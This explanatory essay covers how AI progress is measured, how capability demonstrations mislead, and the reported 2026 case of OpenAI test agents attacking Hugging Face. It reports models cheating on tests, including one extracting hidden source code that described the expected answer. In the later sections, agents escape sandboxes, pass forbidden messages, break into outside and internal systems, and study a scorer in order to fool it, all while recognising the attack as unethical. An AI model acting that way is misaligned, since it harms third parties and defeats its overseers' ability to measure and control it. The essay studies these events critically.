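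Progress on the index is roughly a straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially, partly because the two use different units. When Nguyen and Fithian estimated ability directly from successes and failures, without converting it into hours, their estimates rose almost exactly in line with the logarithm of METR's horizons, so steady gains in ability appear as exponential growth in hours. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as degrees Celsius do, so scores can be used to rank models but not to settle whether progress is exponential. This is a fair objection to treating the curve on METR's chart as a law of nature. The hours are still meaningful, because a buyer of software cares whether a model can do a day's work or a minute's.

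AI models quickly approach the maximum score on individual benchmarks. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI later found errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers, and in June 2026 it released a corrected set with 43 problems in Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that set in September. The two scores come from different tests, but the corrections cannot explain most of the gap. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the best model at launch had been wrongly marked down on all of them, its true score would still have been below 50%.

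ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge, changed less. The best systems scored in the low single digits when it appeared in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 77% in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*.

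### Faults in the tests

The time horizon is least certain for the newest models, because measuring it requires tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so the 95% confidence interval for its 12-hour horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned, in a post that Lee quotes, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Shashwat Goel, a critic cited by The Decoder, counted only 14 tasks in METR's earlier suite that took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 differed. The longer tasks added in November help, but they take people so long that METR had to estimate the times for many of them.

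Cheating is a newer problem. METR defines it as exploiting faults in the test or using forbidden methods instead of solving the task. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR wrote that its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated such attempts.

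The way METR counts cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon. Suppose, as an invented example, that on 16-hour tasks a model succeeds honestly in 40% of attempts, cheats in 30% and fails in 30%. Its success rate would be 40% if METR counted cheating as failure, 57% if it discarded those attempts and 70% if it counted them as successes. If the success rate fell with task length as steeply as Claude Opus 4.5's, the horizons would be about 8, 26 and 68 hours respectively. Counting cheating as failure may be too harsh, because the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly, but counting it as success measures skill at breaking tests.

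A faulty test can also understate a model's ability. SWE-bench Verified asks models to repair real open-source programs and checks the repairs with the programs' own tests. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. That is 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a perfect programmer with no inside knowledge might score only about 84%. OpenAI also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions, which suggests that the answers were in their training data. Flawed tests lower scores while training on the answers raises them, so correcting a published score requires knowing the size of both effects.

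The second fault, called contamination, is hard to rule out. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies that concluded that no method of detecting it works consistently. They also describe selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. If a company tests ten equally good variants and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

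Critics also object to the time horizon's human baseline. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, calls the sample of people who did the tasks small and biased, and says the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. METR's tasks rarely involve other people, scarce resources or mistakes with serious consequences, as its researchers acknowledged from the start. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care put into the tasks but rejects the time people take as a measure of difficulty. People take longer to copy out a long document than to spot the flaw in a short proof, yet the copying is easier for a computer.

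### Whether the faults could produce the whole trend

Most of these faults change the level of the curve more than its slope. If every human time were overstated by a factor of two, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Errors that grow with task length affect the slope more. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 4 minutes to 12 hours, a factor of 180, in about 35 months. If METR had overstated the human time for the longest tasks by a factor of three, the true growth would be a factor of 60, and the doubling time would rise from 4.7 months to 5.9. Even the bottom of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 hours, is 75 times GPT-4's horizon.

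Nguyen and Fithian found one distortion in the chart's slope. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The chart therefore exaggerates progress in roughly 2023 and 2024, when models were passing through that range, but not since. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that growth was exponential.

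Contamination could create a trend only if it became worse with each new model. This is possible, since answers spread across the internet over time, but Marcus notes that METR kept most of its problems unpublished. Training aimed at tests is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Developers now train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, and METR's original tasks are all of this kind. A model could get better at such tasks each year without improving much at anything else, and keeping the problems secret would not prevent this.

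The best check on the scaling evidence is how AI performs in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents completed real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in such work and that the overstatement is growing.

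OpenAI's figures support him on the length of the horizon. A curve like METR's, fitted to those four numbers, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra is nearly 20 times as long. But the same fit implies that the horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but still very fast. Naam had seen no clear upward trend in earlier data from OpenAI. Four numbers from one company cannot settle the rate, and researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. Still, if the trend came entirely from faulty tests, there would be no reason to expect success on real tasks to double in seven months.

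### What a ceiling would look like

A trend that is exponential today could flatten later. The usual model is an S-shaped logistic curve, on which the horizon h approaches a ceiling C:

growth rate of h = g(1 − h/C)

Here g is the growth rate when h is far below the ceiling. If the initial doubling time is 3.6 months, growth slows as follows.

| Horizon as a share of the ceiling | Growth compared with the start | Doubling time at that rate |
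|---|---|---|
| close to zero | 100% | 3.6 months |
| 10% | 90% | 4.0 months |
| 25% | 75% | 4.8 months |
| 50% | 50% | 7.2 months |
| 90% | 10% | 36 months |

When the horizon reaches a tenth of its ceiling, growth is only 10% slower than at the start. METR's data could not reveal such a small change, because a 10% slowdown would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 146, well inside the interval of 107 to 161 days. So if the horizon is now 40 hours, a ceiling at 400 hours would be almost undetectable, even though growth would fall to half its original rate within about ten months. A ceiling a thousand times higher, or no ceiling at all, would fit the data equally well.

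Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data up to November 2025 and found that it had passed its inflection point in June 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. But squaring the error in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. A curve that is 20% too high for a model with a 160-minute horizon adds 1,024 to the total, while one that is ten times too high for a model with a one-minute horizon adds only 81.

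A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling. The best models of June 2025 had horizons of under two hours by METR's figures at the time, so the ceiling would have been below four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in the data, had already passed it. Ge and colleagues said that they were not making a firm forecast and that the data alone could not rule out either shape. They also proposed a second model, in which progress is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. In that model, the reasoning curve reached its inflection point in June 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no sign of a slowdown, though a trend fitted over years would be slow to reflect one that had begun in June.

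The failure of the first curve does not refute the idea behind their second model, which is that an exponential trend can consist of a series of methods that each level off. Such a trend lasts only as long as new methods keep arriving. *metr time horizons now 10x year* forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for a related reason. Companies have rapidly increased the share of compute they use to train models through trial and error, and a fiftyfold increase, from 1% of the total to 50%, cannot be repeated.

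A slowdown would not prove that a ceiling was near. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. A shortage of money or chips could therefore slow growth even if the method had no limit, and growth would recover if the resources did.

### Longer tasks and superintelligence

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts a working year as 2,000 hours. A time horizon of 40 hours would reach 2,000 after 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at 3.6 months each. If the trend held for that long, models would complete half of the year-long software tasks in a suite like METR's. This would be an enormous change, but by itself it would only match what a skilled person can do in a year. A time horizon also cannot represent work that people could never complete, because it requires tasks with a known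 or estimated human time. METR's measure ignores how long the AI takes, so it would not show whether a model did a year's work in a day, though that speed would matter a great deal.

The trend also holds mainly for software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried to apply the method to questions about videos, the time humans needed was a poor predictor of AI success. They report the same of a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that covered a broad range of economically useful tasks. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires superiority in virtually all domains, so even rapid progress in one domain is not enough. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* made a similar point in May 2025, when many readers took METR's first chart to mean that AGI would arrive within five years.

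Extrapolating METR's trend to superintelligence assumes that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks. METR's November update began to test this. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan had predicted that AI would not pull far ahead of people in some fields, welcomed the new tests and was not surprised by the results. The results count against the view that judgement comes automatically with longer time horizons. But they are a first measurement, and low scores can rise quickly. A year and a half before GPT-6 Astra, the best systems could barely solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Learning whether judgement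 is improving nearly as fast as coding will require repeating the tests with newer models.

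## How a capability demonstration can mislead

Most people hear about a new AI system through a video, a score in a launch announcement or a news story about a discovery, rather than through METR's reports. The company that built the system usually supplies the material. A demonstration is staged if its makers arranged or described the conditions so that the system appears more capable than it is. Often the system is real and every published sentence is true, but the audience doesn't know one fact that would change its mind.

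### People out of sight

The oldest way to fake a machine's capability is to have a person do the work. In 1770 the inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen showed Empress Maria Theresa a life-sized figure in Turkish dress that seemed to play chess by itself. The Turk, as it was called, toured for decades and won most of its games, including one against Napoleon. A chess master hidden in the cabinet under the board moved the pieces with levers and magnets. Before a game, the exhibitor opened the cabinet's doors one after another while the player slid from side to side to stay out of view. Looking inside made the audience trust the machine more, even though the exhibitor controlled what they saw.

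Edgar Allan Poe argued in 1836 that a true chess machine would play perfectly, so the occasional mistakes of the Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, showed that a person was controlling it. A person was, but Poe's premise was wrong, since real chess computers lost games for decades. Better evidence came from a Baltimore newspaper, which reported that two youths had seen the chess master William Schlumberger climb out of the cabinet. A former owner's son published the first full explanation in 1857, three years after a fire destroyed the machine.

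The Turk's mechanical arm could move chess pieces, but a hidden chess master chose the moves. Exposing this did not prove that other machines couldn't play chess, and in 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built one that played a simple endgame unaided.

A milder form of the same trick appeared in October 2024 at a Tesla event near Los Angeles, where the company's humanoid robots, called Optimus, served drinks and chatted with guests. Bloomberg reported a few days later that employees had controlled many of these interactions remotely, although the robots had walked using their own software. At the event, the voice of one robot had told a guest that a human was assisting it. The event showed that the robots could walk by themselves and had hands good enough for a person to serve drinks with. That is a real engineering achievement, but it is much less than a robot that can tend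 a bar by itself.

### Edited footage and chosen tasks

Google's December 2023 video *Hands-on with Gemini* seemed to show a model watching a person's hands and answering spoken questions at once. When Bloomberg Opinion columnist Parmy Olson asked Google how the video was made, a spokesperson said it was by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text", Android Authority reports. Google then confirmed this to the BBC and admitted that the model had not been responding to voice or video, according to the BBC's *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

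The video's description did carry a warning, which Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes, that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. A viewer would take this to mean that someone had sped up a real conversation. Google published the actual prompts the same day in a blog post for developers. In the video, the model appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from moving hands. According to the blog post, it had received still pictures of all three gestures together, with a hint that they belonged to a game.

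Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video "is completely real" (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). The answers may have been real, but the conversation never took place. The model could interpret images, as The Decoder (2023) concluded, but GPT-4 could already do that. The editing made the model also appear to respond quickly, converse in speech and understand moving pictures. About a year later, Google and OpenAI both offered assistants that could hold live conversations about video, so the demonstration had shown something possible but not yet available.

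An unedited video can also mislead if its makers choose a task that suits the system. In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, "the first AI software engineer", along with a $21 million investment. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the "AI developer" a threat to jobs*, Cognition said that Devin had set a record on the SWE-bench programming benchmark and had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work. One of Cognition's videos showed Devin working on an Upwork job.

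80 Level's *First AI software engineer creators are accused of lying* reports that Carl, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, went through this video step by step and accused Cognition of lying. The customer had asked for instructions for running an existing image-recognition model on a rented server, and Devin did not deliver them. Some of the errors it fixed were in code it had written itself. Carl did the job in about half an hour, while the time stamps in Devin's chat ran into the next day. prog.world's *Devin AI* points out that Cognition did not pick the job at random, since the footage shows the search for a suitable one.

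Advertisers normally choose good examples, so a single success in a demonstration is almost no evidence of reliability. Cognition reported that Devin solved 13.86% of a random sample of SWE-bench problems. A system with that success rate has about a 78% chance of completing at least one of ten unrelated jobs, and a company can then show only a successful job in its video.

The benchmark score was nevertheless a large advance, since the previous best for an unassisted system was 1.96%. Within weeks, researchers at Princeton released a free system that did almost as well, so Cognition probably did not invent its figure. In January 2025, three programmers at Answer.AI, a research company, reported that over a month of use Devin had succeeded at three of their 20 tasks and failed at 14, with inconclusive results on the other three. That 15% success rate is much closer to Cognition's benchmark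 score than to what the phrase "software engineer" implies.

### Scores that depend on who runs the test

A company can test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented that a handful of companies could test models privately on the voting site Chatbot Arena and withdraw scores they did not like. Meta tested at least 27 versions before it released Llama 4, and with that many attempts, luck alone can raise the best score considerably.

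New votes on the winning version would remove this error, but not the advantage of companies that have data from the site. Such a company can train its model to please the site's voters without making it better at anything else. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, and the paper estimates that even a little extra data of this kind could improve results by up to 112% on a test with similar questions.

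In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. Meta disclosed this tuning in small print. When the site tested the version that people could download, it came 32nd. The site's operators disputed parts of the paper and replied that any company could test several versions, which helps developers find the one people prefer. That is a good reason to allow private tests, but it doesn't justify keeping the number of attempts secret.

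In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved 25.2% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, when the previous best was 2.0%. Epoch AI disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. A post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to this in January. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, most of the more than 60 mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role, and OpenAI had access to much of the data, though not all.

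*'Manipulative and disgraceful'* (Meyer, 2025) reported how critics seized on the news. Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, and Epoch AI's staff said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder quotes him as saying that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems that OpenAI had never seen. Even that test could detect only a large advantage from having seen the problems. With 50 unseen problems, the measured score of a model whose true score is 25% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

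Epoch AI promised in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the outset. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI tested it on the benchmark and measured about 10%, some 15 points below OpenAI's December result. The whole gap cannot be attributed to deception, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had allowed more compute for each problem, and Epoch AI had changed the set of problems. Even so, 10% was five times the earlier record, and it came from a test that OpenAI did not run.

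### Who made the discovery

Disputes over credit are harder to settle, because the result can be real even if the account of how it was produced is wrong. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) announced that Claude had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had told Claude to search public DNA databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20.

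One agent noticed that, in viruses that infect bacteria, a gene for such an enzyme sat beside a long row of evenly spaced repeats. The arrangement, which Anthropic named ART, resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic's scientists then did the laboratory work and found that the virus copies the row into separate pieces of RNA.

Earlier researchers had already identified the enzyme. Only the arrangement around it was new, and nobody knows what that does. Some of the enthusiasm went beyond this. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might be a new mechanism for editing genes. In remarks that Anthropic released, Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats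 "genuinely intriguing".

The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that a few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said Claude's finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. In The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA more than a year ago, using the same experimental data that Anthropic credits its agents with finding. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and he worries that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that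 its biologists could not see them.

Mestre's group may have been first without having published, and Claude may still have found the same thing without using his drafts. Anthropic's best evidence that it did is in the preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. They report that transcripts show an agent reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats, and that signals inside the model responded to repeated DNA. This explains how Claude could have noticed the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that something in its training had made this family of enzymes seem more interesting than thousands of others.

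An independent auditor could check the training data for Mestre's drafts, or repeat the agents' search with a model whose training ended before he uploaded them. Until somebody does this, nobody outside Anthropic can judge how independent the discovery was. However, if a specialist had considered these enzymes worth four years of work, his complaint supports the part of the announcement about the agents having picked out something worth studying.

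### What the harness contributes

GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ by 37 points, although the same organisation measured both. The test puts a system into small game-like worlds without instructions, and the system has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, with the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher figure, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*.

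The two organisations had argued about this in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it with two settings that retained the reasoning and summarised older material. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that companies may use general settings available to every customer if they report the settings and their cost, but may not use a harness that was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge about it.

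By that rule, 99.9% is a legitimate score for the product that customers can buy, but a poor basis for comparing Astra with a competitor's model that had to use the Standard harness. A common harness can also be unfair, because it may remove a feature that one model was trained to rely on. People who play the games remember their earlier moves, so a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage.

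Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, also reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch, which is a reason to be careful with first-day figures. But the headline is overstated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with similar help, so the model probably accounts for most of the difference between that and Astra's 99.9%. Astra's lower score was also twice the record of 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 set in July. According to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 "未知に挑む力"人間超える*, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize itself says that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI, because the test covers only small, closed worlds.

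### What to check

Each of these cases turned on a question that someone could have asked on the first day:

1. Who chose the task? The best answer is that an outsider chose it after the developers had finished the system, or drew it at random from a large set.
2. How many attempts were there? The count should include other tasks, other versions of the model and results that nobody published.
3. What did people do? They may have controlled the system, given hints, picked the best of its answers or done the laboratory work.
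4. Can outsiders repeat it? They need the same version of the model, the same settings and the cost of a run.
5. Who could have exposed a fraud? A secret lasts longest when few people know it and all of them profit from it, as with the Turk. Millions of people can test a released model, but an unreleased one has only its developers and invited guests as witnesses.
6. Does the result survive a neutral set-up? If it doesn't, the next thing to find out is what the company's own set-up added.

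Funding is relevant to nearly all the ways a capability demonstration can mislead, because whoever pays for a test may influence the choice of tasks, see the answers in advance or decide what gets published.

Astra's result does well on this list. An outside organisation wrote the tasks, kept them private, ran the test and published both scores, so only the emphasis in OpenAI's announcement needed correcting. The enzyme announcement does less well because Anthropic chose the problem, ran the search, did the experiments and controls the training data. Other laboratories can still look for the repeats in public DNA databases, so the existence of ART is much easier to confirm than Claude's independence. Mathematical proofs are similar, since anyone competent can check one without knowing who or what produced it.

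A demonstration that fails a check is weaker evidence for its claim, but the failure does not show that the claim is false. Someone who learned in 2023 that Google had edited its Gemini video should have returned to what they believed about Gemini before watching it, and perhaps trusted Google's next video less. The editing was not evidence about what AI could eventually do.

### The same questions for accusers

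A report that a company faked its AI can be as misleading as the company's advertising. After the British start-up Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, a story spread widely that its AI assistant, Natasha, was actually 700 engineers in India. The story was entertaining, and few people who repeated it seem to have asked who could confirm it. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* checked it with former employees and rejected it. Since 2021 the company had openly told customers that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks" who built the apps, and by 2024 it had a real code generator, which it showed in videos. Critics could fairly have objected that at least one of those videos cuts from the request to the finished code, so viewers could not tell how long the program took.

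Carl's criticism of Devin is more convincing because others can repeat his work. He used Cognition's own footage, did the same job himself and said how long it took. By contrast, a screenshot of a chatbot's silly mistake often comes without the model's name, its settings or how many times someone had to ask. Critics who publish only the worst of 50 answers are being as selective as a company that publishes only the best.

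Accusers have interests too. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had some co-authors who worked for Cohere, which sells models that compete with Meta's and OpenAI's, and a YouTube channel earns more from a scandal than from a modest correction. These interests don't make their findings wrong. Similarly, a company wants publicity whether its result is true or false, so that motive isn't evidence either way. But a company that wants publicity will probably publish its successes and leave out its failures, which is why the number of attempts matters so much.

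Choosing who gets early access is another form of selection. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that enthusiasts could try the model before its launch but sceptics could not. He called this sound marketing that often misleads. He still judged Astra "pretty impressive", but doubted that it would do as well on open-ended real-world tasks. Praise from a critic usually carries more weight than praise from an invited guest, but Marcus also had something to gain. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models, and he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra had solved ARC-AGI-3 partly by writing compact symbolic models of each game.

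## The charge that AI danger is advertised

Some critics think AI companies publicise things that ought to embarrass them because people who hear that a model is dangerous will assume it is powerful. If these critics are right, an alarming report from an AI company deserves the same suspicion as an edited demonstration video.

Critics who make this charge usually start with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. In *Be skeptical of OpenAI’s rogue hacker agent story*, a Guardian article from July 2026, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun recalls being annoyed, because he thought the risks were overblown and he could learn little about a model he couldn't use. Five months after the announcement, Microsoft invested $1 billion in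 OpenAI. Thickstun sees this as the start of a pattern: "loudly proclaim how dangerous AI is, and investors will hear how powerful it is".

OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 proved exaggerated. Two recent graduates built their own version within months, and when OpenAI released the full model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. But GPT-2 was unusually capable for its time and set records on seven of eight standard tests of predicting text. Microsoft could have invested because of those results, so the timing does not show that fear led to the investment.

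### The break-in at Hugging Face

The charge returned in July 2026 over a much more serious event. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an AI has to exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. Some got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

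| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | OpenAI's agents carry out the attack |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose AI was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |
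| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents had used four accounts on other services |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff tell a security conference that agents had been exchanging forbidden messages since May |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

Thickstun called the affair "primarily a public-relations story" in the Hindustan Times interview *‘Primarily a PR story’*. In Futurism's *Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI*, Wilkins (2026) accused OpenAI of using scare tactics to manipulate public opinion.

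This charge can mean that OpenAI invented the break-in, provoked it deliberately, described a real event misleadingly, or presented poor security as a sign of advanced intelligence. Thickstun does not claim that OpenAI invented the break-in. He accepts that language models are getting good at finding security flaws and that people can use them to break into systems.

### Whether it happened

The best evidence that the break-in happened comes from the victim, Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared five days before OpenAI came forward. It described an attack by an autonomous AI system, with more than 17,000 recorded events, and said that the model responsible was still unknown. Hugging Face had also called in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. To invent the attack, it would have had to mislead the police and its own customers about a failure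 that embarrassed it.

Hindustan Times claims that no one really cared until OpenAI publicized the story. But Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) had covered it the day before OpenAI's announcement. Gil's *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a third company, the cloud company Modal, then confirmed part of the story by acknowledging that the agents had used a customer's application.

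Hugging Face is not a neutral source, because its business depends on openly shared models. It said in its announcement that commercial models had refused to analyse the attack, so its staff had used an open one. The company had a commercial reason to stress this detail, but little reason to invent a break-in.

Two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, then spent six days at OpenAI reviewing its side of the events. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers had around 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, including their reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the board,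 many of them fragments of files.

To check whether important transcripts were missing, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. This check is limited because OpenAI supplied both the messages and the transcripts. But to fake the break-in, OpenAI would have had to make all of this material consistent with itself and with records at Hugging Face that OpenAI did not control. The claim that OpenAI invented the break-in is therefore not credible.

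### What the reviewers could not inspect

Wijk and colleagues took no payment, and OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis. But OpenAI chose the period they examined, and the agreement limited them to seven questions about the agents and the test. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and how it had investigated itself. The reviewers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents.

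OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public. The reviewers said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from omissions they pointed out, one of which concerned how the main model was trained. A commenter on the version at *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation.

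The complaint is fair, although the narrow scope does not make the findings wrong. METR itself had described a more thorough investigation, which would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The Indian Express' *Did OpenAI’s AI agents go ‘rogue’?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wanted OpenAI to publish the agents' records so that any researcher could study them.

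The reviewers also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise it. They warned that the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have misled them. They had not caught it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

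### Whether OpenAI provoked it

In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, Marcus called the event "a training exercise, not a real-life incident". Although the test was an exercise, the attack was real, because the agents broke into servers that a company was using and took real credentials. His stronger point was that OpenAI had "stacked the deck" by switching off safeguards that its public models have. He still thought the event should be a wake-up call.

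OpenAI did create conditions that encouraged cheating. The designers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Some agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's models can for customers, which gave them plenty of time to look for another way to pass.

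But none of this shows that OpenAI wanted an attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions allowed only one specified weakness for each task and warned that any other method would fail. In the transcripts, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, then joined in anyway. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact prompt, so the public has only the reviewers' description of it.

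OpenAI's behaviour also fits poorly with a planned stunt. On 17 July it was still asking Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, its agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. A determined company could have staged this too, but a company seeking publicity would have had little reason to lose control of its own computers as well.

Whether OpenAI was reckless remains an open question. OpenAI says that one of its teams noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They rebuilt the affected system, and the cyber tests resumed. The reviewers could not investigate who had known what before then. No published evidence shows that OpenAI provoked the attack on purpose, but its own account shows that it missed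 warnings.

### Whether OpenAI described it misleadingly

OpenAI's first account contained at least one important error. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) relayed OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to get the benchmark's answer key. Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, because they believed it would check whether they had found the answer in the permitted way.

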